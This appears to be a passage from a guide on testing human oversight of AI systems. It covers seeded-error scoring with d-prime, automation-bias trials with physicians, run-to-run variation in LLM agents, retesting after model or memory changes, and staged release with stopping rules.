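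Behaviour, survey answers and interviews are most useful when they concern the same person and the same event. Suppose five of ten operators report high trust in the AI, and five of the ten approve a dangerous command. If the same five did both, too much trust is a plausible explanation, but if the five who approved the command reported low trust, the tester needs another explanation. The survey and log averages, taken separately, would be the same in both cases.

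The tester gives each participant a code and sets every recording to the same clock. Boring and colleagues use the simulator's log as that clock, so they can match an operator's grimace on video to the moment when he was unable to start an emergency cooling system. Such reactions can contradict what an operator reports in a questionnaire, since some operators give the answers they think the tester wants.

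Questions can also change the behaviour testers want to observe. If the tester pauses a scenario to ask whether the data feed is working, the radiologist will probably check it as soon as the scenario resumes. Even a neutral pause gives her time to think. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians had to judge every citation before they could revise an answer. Busy doctors might never open the citations, so this step may have made the participants more careful than usual, or more easily persuaded.

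Testers can reduce this problem by mixing the question that matters with several that don't, or by waiting until the scenario ends to ask. Waiting doesn't affect behaviour during the scenario, but it relies on memory, and by then the operator may know how things turned out. Testers can check for the problem directly by running some sessions without questions and seeing whether operators notice the fault less often.

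### Two groups with the same approval rate

Managers often monitor oversight by counting approvals, because software records them automatically. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. Two groups of operators each approve 90. One group rejects the 10 wrong ones, while the other rejects 10 at random.

| | Careful group | Random group, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations approved | 90 | 81 |
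| Wrong recommendations approved | 0 | 9 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 10 | 1 |
| Approval rate | 90% | 90% |

Without operators, 10 wrong recommendations would have gone through. The random group still lets 9 through and also blocks 9 right ones, so it makes 18 wrong decisions. In about a third of such batches, it would catch none of the wrong recommendations.

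A 90 per cent approval rate might falsely reassure a manager who knows that the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Perfect oversight would produce that rate, but so could operators who approve wrong recommendations and reject correct ones. To tell the two apart, somebody has to establish which recommendations were wrong. In ordinary work this can take months, and an error that everybody missed may never be discovered.

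### Scoring seeded errors

Testers can avoid the wait by planting errors themselves. They mix these errors with output they have confirmed is correct, then calculate the hit rate, which is the share of wrong items the operator rejects, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct items the operator rejects. The careful group has a hit rate of 100 per cent and a false-alarm rate of zero. Both rates are 10 per cent for the random group.

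Signal detection theory, which the missed-clot example used earlier, combines the two rates into a measure of how well someone distinguishes wrong items from right ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The measure is called d-prime. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.28 and 5 per cent becomes −1.64. The random group's d-prime is 0 because its two rates are equal. The next table compares three imaginary operators who approve an AI agent's commands.

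| Operator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 30% | 1.8 |
| Ben | 90% | 5% | 2.9 |
| Carla | 56% | 5% | 1.8 |

Anna and Carla distinguish bad commands from good ones about equally well, but Anna rejects commands more readily. If 10 of 1,000 commands are bad, Anna lets 1 bad command through on average and blocks 297 good ones, while Carla lets 4 or 5 through and blocks about 50. Testers should therefore report the rates of bad commands let through and good commands blocked, as well as d-prime. Carla could catch more bad commands by being more suspicious, but to match Ben she would need better information or more skill.

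Accuracy and reliance scores don't show where operators set this threshold for rejecting output. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an interface can shift the threshold while both scores stay the same. The best threshold also depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the operator. In the model from *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people who are about as accurate as the AI do best with no general leaning towards or against its advice. Leaning towards the advice helps them if the AI is more accurate, but can hurt them if they are more accurate than the AI.

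A tester can also start from a requirement. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) calculates that catching 90 per cent of errors with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate requires a d-prime of 2.93, which Ben just reaches. In the paper's illustration, an organisation catches 91.1 per cent of errors with an automated checker and 50 per cent without it, at the same false-alarm rate. A tester who measured performance only with the checker running would learn little about how many errors the organisation would catch if the checker failed.

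Small tests give imprecise estimates. Someone who catches 18 of 20 seeded errors has a measured hit rate of 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent. D-prime assumes that an operator's suspicion varies as much among wrong items as among right ones. Research on airport baggage screening suggests that this assumption can fail, so testers should check it by asking operators how sure they were of each decision.

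### Choosing errors that are hard enough

Errors planted to test a reviewer can easily be too obvious. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in scientific papers, 10 in each. The first errors were so basic that the models caught them at once. To make harder ones, the test's designers sometimes had to delete text, such as a sentence explaining how a key measure was calculated. The same method would suit tests of people who approve an AI's work, because what a proposal leaves out can make it dangerous.

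The errors should also resemble those that the AI makes at its current settings. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) studied human review of matches proposed by face-recognition software. Stricter security settings produced fewer false matches, but the remaining ones were harder for reviewers to catch. Reviewers also did better with some algorithms than with others that performed about equally well when tested alone.

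Suppose an old setting produces 100 false matches and reviewers catch 60, so 40 get through. A stricter setting produces 60 false matches, but reviewers catch only 20, so 40 still get through. A tester who kept using seeded errors from the old setting would assume that reviewers still catch 60% and predict that only 24 would get through.

### Whether the operator can still act in time

An operator who spots an error but can't prevent the harm has not provided effective oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that action is necessary and enough control to carry it out. A test should therefore count a seeded error as caught only if the operator prevents the simulated damage.

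Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe a similar rule at airports. If a baggage screener doesn't report a projected threat within a set time, the machine displays a message that the screener missed it.

The time available depends partly on how many things the operator supervises. Suppose an operator checks several AI agents in turn, for 20 seconds each. A bad command appears at a random moment and does permanent damage two minutes later. The operator recognises 90 per cent of the bad commands they check and needs 10 seconds to stop one. To prevent the damage, the operator must therefore begin the check within 90 seconds of the command appearing.

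| Agents supervised | Bad commands that the operator reaches in time | Bad commands stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 90% |
| 8 | 56% | 51% |
| 16 | 28% | 25% |

The operator's ability to recognise a bad command is the same in each row. A test with four agents would show good oversight, but the result would not apply to a company that gave each operator 16. Real operators may also rush when they fall behind, which would lower the 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues expect this problem to grow in military command, because agents that delegate to other agents give the operator less time to intervene and more to supervise.

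Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 tasks.

Test sessions also need to last as long as real shifts. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the European Union lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time to prevent a decline in performance, though researchers know little about how performance changes over time. A ten-minute test likewise can't measure how performance changes in people who approve an AI's proposals all day.

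### How seeding changes the operator

As with the clots in the earlier example, operators will probably catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. If an AI is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and testers plant errors in another 4 per cent, operators meet five times as many errors as before, and the share they catch may fall once the planting stops. Airports avoid this problem by projecting threat images permanently, so the measured rate applies to screening with the projections.

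Seeded errors can also reduce operators' trust in the AI. Operators who keep catching errors may think the AI is less reliable than it is and begin to reject correct answers. Testers can watch for a rising false-alarm rate. They can also reveal each seeded error immediately after the operator responds, which prevents a false impression of the AI and gives the operator practice. But operators who know that most of the errors they see are planted may treat a real one as another exercise.

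Testers can measure these effects by giving groups of operators different numbers of seeded errors, from very few to many, and comparing their responses to the same few test cases. If the groups respond alike, seeding probably had little effect. Each seeded error also needs a block that stops it from taking effect if the operator approves it.

### Experiments on automation bias

Some of the clearest early evidence comes from the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues described earlier, in which even very experienced radiologists were right far less often when the supposed AI was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the accuracy of moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent.

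More recent trials use LLMs. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in how LLMs work and how to judge their output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the others, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

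The physicians who received unchanged recommendations scored 84.9 per cent, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted the AI voluntarily, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial is good evidence that wrong advice leads to worse decisions than right advice. It had no unaided group, so it can't show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites another experiment that did have an unaided baseline. Among 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below its level without AI.

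The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the whole loss occurred in those three, it was about 28 points per flawed case. An AI that was wrong in one case in 20 would then lower the average by 1.4 points, if physicians responded to rare errors as they did to common ones. They might be less alert to rare errors, which would make each one more harmful.

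*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports more reassuring evidence from a randomized trial in real clinics. The researchers looked for signs that physicians who received the chatbot's help were copying its assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against widespread copying, but nobody had planted errors, and such an analysis could easily miss a few wrong assessments that physicians adopted.

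Most of the randomized evidence comes from written cases in which all the information is available from the start. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* instead tested a voice assistant that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient. Advice at that stage could influence which questions physicians ask, an effect that a trial with written cases can't measure.

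### Training, displays and explanations

The Pakistani trial shows that wrong advice could still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. To find out, testers would need four groups: trained physicians given sound advice, trained physicians given flawed advice, and the same two groups of untrained physicians. Training is worthwhile for safety if it narrows the gap in performance between physicians given sound advice and those given flawed advice, without making them reject right answers.

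*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which changing the display helped physicians with AI training. All 72 physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

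The reason for the improvement is less clear. The ratings came from three other LLMs, so the display showed physicians which recommendations those models had rated poorly. This extra information may have raised the physicians' scores without making them more careful. Planted errors are also probably easier for other models to detect than errors that all the models would have made. A stricter test would include such shared errors, so that physicians would sometimes see a green light beside a wrong recommendation.

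Explanations of AI recommendations have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations didn't remove the harm. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

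Citations had a similar effect in the study by Chanda and colleagues. Physicians who had started with a wrong answer switched to CORA's right one 76.9 per cent of the time if they thought at least one citation supported it, and 34.0 per cent of the time if they didn't. But citations that seemed supportive also made physicians much easier to mislead. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 decisions where at least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer, compared with 23 of 25 where none did.

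These last figures are small, and physicians chose their own ratings. Perhaps CORA's most plausible errors also came with the most relevant texts and would have misled people even without citations. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to separate these explanations. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with sources that support them, contradict them or merely cover the same topic, and show some answers without a source.

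## Making the test repeatable and knowing when to repeat it

If two teams ran the experiment that Chanda and colleagues propose, they would test different physicians, and CORA might word some answers differently for the second team. Their results would differ even if neither team made a mistake. Testers need to know how much difference to expect before they can judge whether an update has made a system worse or whether last year's result still applies.

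### Three meanings of reproducibility

People use "reproducible" in three senses. In the strictest sense, replaying the same input gives the same output, word for word. In a looser sense, the distribution of results over many runs stays the same. For example, an agent may propose an unsafe command in about 3 runs out of 100 both this week and next week, although nobody can predict which 3. In the last sense, different tests lead to the same conclusion, as when another team tests other operators and also finds that they stop at least 90 per cent of unsafe commands.

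| Part of the system | What a tester can expect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed, worklist and other conventional software | Identical output | The tester replays recorded input with its original timing |
| Model on the tester's own computers | Identical output | The model, software and hardware stay the same, and the software has a deterministic mode |
| Model on a provider's servers | Same distribution of results | The provider doesn't change the model or how it runs |
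| Agent with live tools | Same distribution of results | Tools, data and memory start each run in the same state |
| Operators | Similar distribution across a group | The groups have similar training and experience |
| Whole system | Same conclusion | The second team follows the same written method |

A second team can follow the method only if the first team wrote it down. O'Hara and Wachtel call for explicit procedures for briefing participants, starting and stopping scenarios, speaking to participants and taking measurements. They also recommend double-blind testing where possible, so that neither the participants nor the staff running the session know which result to expect. Otherwise staff may give participants unintended cues.

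Two teams' results can be consistent even when their figures differ. Suppose one team finds that an AI raises accuracy by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 11) and the other finds 3 points (−2 to 8). Only the first result is statistically significant, but chance could easily produce a 3-point difference. Combined, the results suggest a gain of about 4.5 points (roughly 1 to 8).

### Why a model can vary at temperature zero

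A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and software usually picks one at random, favouring higher scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that developers rely on this in regression suites, the sets of tests they repeat after each change, although answers often vary even at zero.

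The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

Servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order of the additions. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), this is the main reason answers vary at temperature zero. The server would repeat its calculations exactly if it received the same set of requests, but a tester can't control who else is using it. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different word.

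Thinking Machines Lab asked one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers replaced the routines that add numbers with ones that add them in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed the software. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

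Testers who run their own models can now use this method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode in SGLang, a program for running language models. Another approach, *LLM-42* (2026), checks the output, and redoes it if necessary, only for requests that must be repeatable. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains that the overhead of this approach therefore grows roughly with the share of such requests.

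Exact replay still requires the same model, software and type of processor. *DiFR* (2025) points out that real services often mix several kinds of each. A hospital that rents a model from a provider will therefore usually have to measure how much the output varies instead.

### How differences grow over a chain of steps

An early difference between two runs of an agent affects everything the agent does afterwards. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe a customer-service agent that can look up an order or pass the case to a person. A few different tokens can change which of these it does. The agent then gets a different response and bases its next decision on that response.

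If each of 20 steps independently repeats with probability 0.98, the whole path repeats with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Steps | Each repeats with probability 0.98 | Each repeats with probability 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 67% | 98% |
| 100 | 13% | 90% |

This is only a rough guide because real steps aren't independent. A different path can also be harmless, as when an agent reads the same two files in the opposite order. Testers should therefore compare actions and outcomes as well as wording.

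The run-to-run variation that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy found in customer-service tasks also affects tests of programming agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two agent frameworks on 500 programming tasks. They tested each combination ten times at each of two temperatures, 60,000 runs in total. Each combination's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst rounds. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of the tokens.

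Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. It also cut one model's success rate in one framework from 31.4 to 20.4 per cent. A tester who sets it to zero only to make results repeatable may therefore test a worse system than the one people will use.

With the other framework, the same model succeeded in 34.4 per cent of single attempts at its normal temperature. It solved 52.9 per cent of tasks at least once in five attempts, but solved only 15.5 per cent all five times. The last figure matters most to an operator who needs the agent to work every time. If every task had the same 34.4 per cent chance of success, the agent would solve 0.5 per cent of tasks five times in a row. It must therefore be much more dependable on some tasks than on others.

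A stable average can hide variation between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five repeats of a test in which one model's overall score averaged 67 out of 100, with a standard deviation of less than 1. Of the 32 test situations, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some repeats and failed in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expenses task in one run and 0.10 in another. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) looks for the cause of such differences by lining up the records of repeated runs and checking where they diverge.

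Testers have to allow for this variation when they choose what to show operators. Saving one AI output for each scenario gives every operator the same advice, but it captures only one run. Suppose an agent proposes a safe plan in 18 of 20 runs and a dangerous one in 2. If the tester saves one run at random, operators have a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the dangerous plan. She can instead save both plans and test operators on each. If they approve the dangerous plan 30 per cent of the time it appears, they would approve it in about 3 per cent of all runs (0.10 × 0.30).

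Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of how often the dangerous plan occurs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 32 per cent. But the tester can run the agent another thousand times without calling the operators back.

### What to fix and record

Repeated runs measure the system's own variation only if everything else stays the same. In a test with people, that means keeping much more than the software constant.

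| Item | What to record | A change that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, temperature and other settings | The provider updates the model but keeps its name |
| Prompts | All the text the model received, including retrieved documents | An administrator rewords a standing instruction |
| Tools | Versions, permissions and responses | A database gains new records |
| Memory | A copy from the start and end of each session | The agent stores a conclusion and uses it later |
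| Display | Software version, layout and alert settings | Someone mutes the alert sound |
| Instructions | The exact briefing and working procedure | A manager asks staff to clear alerts faster |
| Training | Content, length, date and attendance | New staff learn from colleagues instead of taking the course |

The version number should identify the trained model itself, not just the data and method that produced it. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, list several sources of randomness in training, such as the model's starting values and the order of the training data. A developer who retrains on the same data can therefore get a model that behaves differently.

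For an agent, Hydari and Iqbal would also log how software interpreted each output, whether a safeguard intervened, and any repeated attempts, because the final answer often doesn't show where two runs diverged. With recorded tool responses, a tester can replay a run without a live database. But if a new version of the agent sends the database a different query, the recording won't contain a response to it.

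### Why operators cannot be reset

A tester can't reset a radiologist between sessions the way she can restore an agent's memory from a copy. After one session, the radiologist knows the display better and has formed an opinion of the AI. She may also be tired or remember some of the cases. O'Hara and Wachtel warn that participants who are still learning the interface during a validation will change as it goes on, and they give inadequate training as one cause. If operators practise until their performance levels off, the tester is less likely to mistake learning for a difference between scenarios.

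Trust is harder to stabilise because, as Richard and colleagues point out, it depends on the AI's recent successes and failures. The order of good and bad advice can therefore affect the test result.

Opinions can also change over weeks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work on biology tasks for eight weeks. About half could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Between weeks 2 and 8, the group with language models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet-only group became more convinced that models would have helped.

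### Crossover studies and separate groups

The multi-reader design described earlier is a crossover study, meaning every operator works both with and without the AI. It needs fewer people than a study with a separate group for each condition, because comparing each person's two scores cancels much of the difference between people. For instance, if the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, a crossover study with 12 people is about as precise as a study with two separate groups of 40 people each.

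The drawback is that the first session can affect the second. Let *g* be the true gain from the AI and *p* the improvement from practice between sessions. Let *c* be the carry-over, the effect that using the AI in the first session has on unaided work in the second. Half the operators start with the AI and half without it.

| Order | Measured gain from the AI | Example: g = 8, p = 4, c = −6 |
|---|---|---|
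| AI first | g − p − c | 10 points |
| Unaided first | g + p | 12 points |
| Average of both groups | g − c/2 | 11 points |

Balancing the order cancels the effect of practice but leaves half the carry-over. In the example, operators who have grown used to the AI do 6 points worse when they lose it, which makes the AI look 3 points better than it is.

Researchers call the gap between the two sessions a washout period. It reduces tiredness and memory of particular cases, but people don't forget how to use the software or what the AI taught them. Using different cases of similar difficulty in the second session also reduces the effect of remembering earlier cases, but it doesn't undo changes in skill or trust from the first session.

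The tester can check for carry-over by analysing the first session alone, treating the two halves as separate groups. Nothing has carried over yet, so in the example this comparison would give the true gain of 8 points. It is less precise than the full analysis because it uses only half the data and compares different people, so a small difference between the two results is only weak evidence of carry-over.

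Separate groups are safer when the first session has a lasting effect. Hong and colleagues used them. A crossover would have made little sense in their trial, because people who learned to grow cells in the first half would still know how in the second.

The same problem affects tests of a new software version. Suppose a group of radiologists misses 12 per cent of clots with version 1 in March and 9 per cent with version 2 in September. The new version may be better, or the radiologists may have improved with six months' practice. In September, the tester can instead recruit new operators with similar experience and randomly assign each one to version 1 or version 2, so that both versions are tested under the same conditions.

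### How evidence ages

The biology trial also shows how quickly results can go out of date. It ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

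Only 4 of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 with internet access only (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The models might therefore have done anything from cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. By a standard calculation, detecting even a doubling of the internet group's success rate would probably have taken about 320 people in each group.

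Other results were more favourable to the models. Among participants with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of those without, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, again with a wide uncertainty range (0.74 to 2.62). The trial is good evidence that these models did not make complex laboratory work easy for beginners, but it leaves open whether they helped a little or a lot in relative terms.

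Hong and colleagues released the paper on 18 February 2026, about six months after the last session. By then the companies that supplied the models had released newer ones. The result still described what novices had done with mid-2025 models, but anyone making decisions about the newer models needed a further reason to think it applied to them. A larger trial would have been more precise, but it would probably have taken longer and been even more out of date.

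Changes in users, as well as in models, can make test results outdated. Participants received four hours of training in using language models, and people with another year's experience might get more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues call for further tests in real laboratories as both models and users improve.

### Deciding what to test again

Repeating every test after every change would be wasteful, and repeating only the component tests would miss changes that affect operators. A workable procedure starts from the claims in the assurance case:

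1. Compare the current system with the recorded configuration, so that the list of changes includes any that nobody announced.
2. Find every claim whose evidence depends on something that has changed.
3. Repeat the automated tests that bear on those claims. Run the old and new versions several times on the same inputs, to separate a real change from run-to-run variation.
4. Check whether operators will notice any difference in the content, wording, timing or number of outputs, or face different errors.
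5. If so, repeat the operator tests for the affected claims, with new operators and unused scenarios.
6. Record the decision, the reasons and the person responsible.

| Change | Automated tests to repeat | Tests with operators |
|---|---|---|
| New server, same software | Replay and timing | None if the output and delays match |
| New model version | Component tests and repeated runs | Needed if errors change in number or kind |
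| Smaller alert window | Display check | Needed for claims about noticing alerts |
| New tool for an agent | Permissions, connections and test environment | Needed if operators must approve or stop its actions |
| More stored memory | Comparison with a frozen copy | Needed if recommendations differ more than usual |
| Twice as many cases per operator | Load test | Needed for claims about time, workload and errors caught |

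A more accurate model can still need a new test with operators, because its remaining errors may be harder to catch, as in the face-recognition study. The case in the last row of the table also requires new tests with operators, even though the software is the same.

Unused scenarios are useful because developers may have adjusted the system, perhaps unintentionally, to do well on the old ones. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a set of slides for military testers, advises saving some data for later because testers will almost certainly divide it badly the first time.

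### When memory changes but the version number does not

Some agents store their observations and conclusions and use them in later tasks. Richard and colleagues warn that such an agent can start to behave differently while its version number stays the same, so a rule that requires retesting after each software release would miss the change. In one of their examples, an agent tracks ship movements as naval officers change shifts. It passes on its guesses and observations without distinguishing between them, so the next officer may treat a guess as a sighting.

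The navy could freeze the memory in the state that testers approved, but the agent could then no longer carry information from one shift to the next. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system, including its starting memory, and periodically giving it a sample of the working system's inputs. If the two systems' answers differ more often than usual, the memory may have changed the agent's behaviour.

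The tester first has to compare the frozen copy with itself to learn how often its outputs normally differ. Suppose two runs of the copy disagree on 6 per cent of inputs. In a weekly sample of 200 inputs, she would expect about 12 disagreements from run-to-run variation alone. If she investigates whenever there are 20 or more, chance will cause a false alarm in about 2 per cent of weeks, or roughly once a year. This assumes that disagreements on different inputs are independent.

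When the working agent disagrees with the original copy, it may have learned something useful rather than made an error. The tester can look for the cause by clearing the agent's memory or changing one stored item at a time. She also needs to keep comparing the agent with the original copy. If she replaces that copy every month with the latest version, a slow decline could continue for a year without any month looking unusual.

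### Setting an expiry date

Some changes happen too gradually to count as events, such as staff turnover, new habits and a shift in the kinds of cases. Test evidence therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of events that end its validity early, such as a new model or a serious incident.

The expiry date can depend on how close the system is to its limit. Suppose operators and AI together miss 6 per cent of dangerous cases, the limit is 10 per cent, and small repeat tests suggest that the rate is rising by half a percentage point a month. At that pace, it would reach the limit in eight months. Because the trend is uncertain, the tester might set the expiry date at four months. For a new system with no known trend, she could start with a short period and extend it only if repeat tests give results similar to the first.

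The responsible owner whom Richard and colleagues recommend needs the authority to restrict the system, and everyone should know beforehand what happens if the date passes without a new test. For example, the hospital might turn off the triage flags and list scans in order of arrival. If the only consequence is a reminder email, the hospital will probably keep using the system after its test results have expired.

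### When updates come faster than tests

The main objection is that tests with people can't keep up with model updates. If a provider updates its model every month and an operator study takes three months, two or three new versions will appear before the results do.

The simplest remedy is to update less often. A hospital can stay on one version and test several updates together twice a year. But it goes without improvements and perhaps security fixes in the meantime, and the provider may withdraw the old version before the hospital has tested a new one.

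Developers can also agree in advance on a plan for which changes need no new approval. Richard and colleagues mention the FDA's guidance on such plans for medical devices, which let a manufacturer make a limited range of modifications. For the triage software, a plan might allow retraining on images from a new scanner if the model's errors stay within set limits and the display doesn't change. The plan can cover only changes whose effects on operators have already been studied.

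A standing panel of operators can test an update within days because its members are already trained. They also become unusually experienced test participants, so the tester should replace some of them each time and compare the newcomers with the returning members. For smaller updates, the panel can repeat a few scenarios that target the changed part of the system, and leave the full set for major updates.

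Testers can combine a small operator study with a much larger automated one. Seif and colleagues propose combining evidence from tests with different levels of realism. Suppose automated tests show that a new model is wrong in 4 per cent of cases, and operators in an earlier study caught 80 per cent of the old model's errors. Testers might estimate that operators will miss an error in 0.8 per cent of cases. That estimate would be too low if the new model's errors are harder to spot, so testers should show at least some of them to operators.

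Small changes can also add up. Six successive updates might each raise the miss rate by 1 percentage point, too little for a quick test to detect, but together raise it by 6. Testers therefore need to compare each new version with both its immediate predecessor and the last version that went through a full operator test.

These remedies reduce the need for testing with people but can't replace it when an update changes what operators see or what they have to catch. An organisation that can't test such updates in time has to delay them or limit what the system may do until the results arrive.

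## Moving from the test to real use

Limiting what a new system may do is also a sensible way to introduce it. In a staged release, an organisation starts with one site, task or group of staff, which limits the harm from a mistake, and extends the system only if the results meet conditions set beforehand.

### Releasing a system in stages

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* describes a three-stage release at a breast-screening service. Two readers assessed each mammogram, and an AI flagged some cases for an additional review. The first pilot covered 3,746 cases, an extended pilot 9,112 and live use 15,953. The AI flagged 10.6 per cent of cases in the first pilot and 11.2 per cent in the extended pilot. Before going live, the service moved to a stricter threshold to match its staff's capacity, and the share fell to 7.4 per cent. Over the three stages, the AI flagged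 2,606 cases. The additional reviews led the service to find 24 more cancers, or about one for every 109 flagged cases, and to recall 70 more women.

A plan for the triage software might look like this. The limits come from the claims in the hazard analysis.

| Stage | Scope | Condition for going further |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One reading room, weekdays, four weeks | Every flag reaches the right patient, and staff report any break in the data feed within 30 minutes |
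| 2 | The same room at all hours, with the software on in some weeks and off in others | Flagged clots get reported sooner, and unflagged ones wait at most 5 minutes longer |
| 3 | A second hospital with different scanners | The second hospital meets the same limits |

The second stage needs the weeks without the software for comparison. Otherwise, if reports came faster after the software arrived, the cause might be a new colleague or a quiet month. Choosing the weeks at random makes such coincidences less likely. Randomly giving the software to half the radiologists would work badly because they share a queue. When one radiologist opens a flagged scan early, her colleagues' scans wait longer, so the software affects the comparison group too. Random assignment by doctor is easier when each doctor sees their own patients.

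A stopping rule sets out which result halts the release, who halts it and how staff work in the meantime. Some events justify stopping at once, such as a flag on the wrong patient. Others happen occasionally without the AI, so the rule must specify how many should trigger a pause. Suppose a hospital normally has two seriously late reports a month. Chance alone would produce six or more in about 2 per cent of months, so the hospital might pause the release at six. But if the software doubled the rate to four a month, the count would reach six in only about one month in five. A lower limit would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms, which may be acceptable if a pause causes little disruption.

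Expanding the release calls for more caution than pausing it. If a tester analyses the accumulated data ten times at the usual 5 per cent significance level, she has about a 19 per cent chance of finding a significant difference at least once, even if the software has no effect. The plan should therefore set in advance when she will judge success, but let her stop the release for harm at any time.

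### What to monitor and why harm is hard to count

| What to record | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | A patient returns with a clot that an earlier report missed | Serious outcomes are rare and may take months to appear |
| Overrides, with reasons | A radiologist dismisses a flag because the clot is old and already treated | Busy staff may pick the first reason on the list |
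| Near misses | A colleague notices a missed clot before the patient goes home | More reports may mean more danger or more willingness to report |
| Workarounds | Staff mute the alert at night | The log still records each alert as delivered |

The remedy for dismissed flags depends on why people dismiss them, just as the remedy for a slow response to an alert depends on its cause. Retraining the model may help if it can't recognise old clots, but not if the alert covers the image that the radiologist is reading. To find workarounds, somebody usually has to watch people work or ask them.

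Outcomes are harder to record because many errors stay hidden unless somebody looks for them. In an invented example, an AI screens 1,000 patients and flags 100, and doctors examine only those 100. They find the disease in 60, but another 20 patients who were not flagged also have it. The hospital's records contain only the 60 flagged cases, so the AI appears to have caught every case when it actually caught 60 of 80, or 75 per cent.

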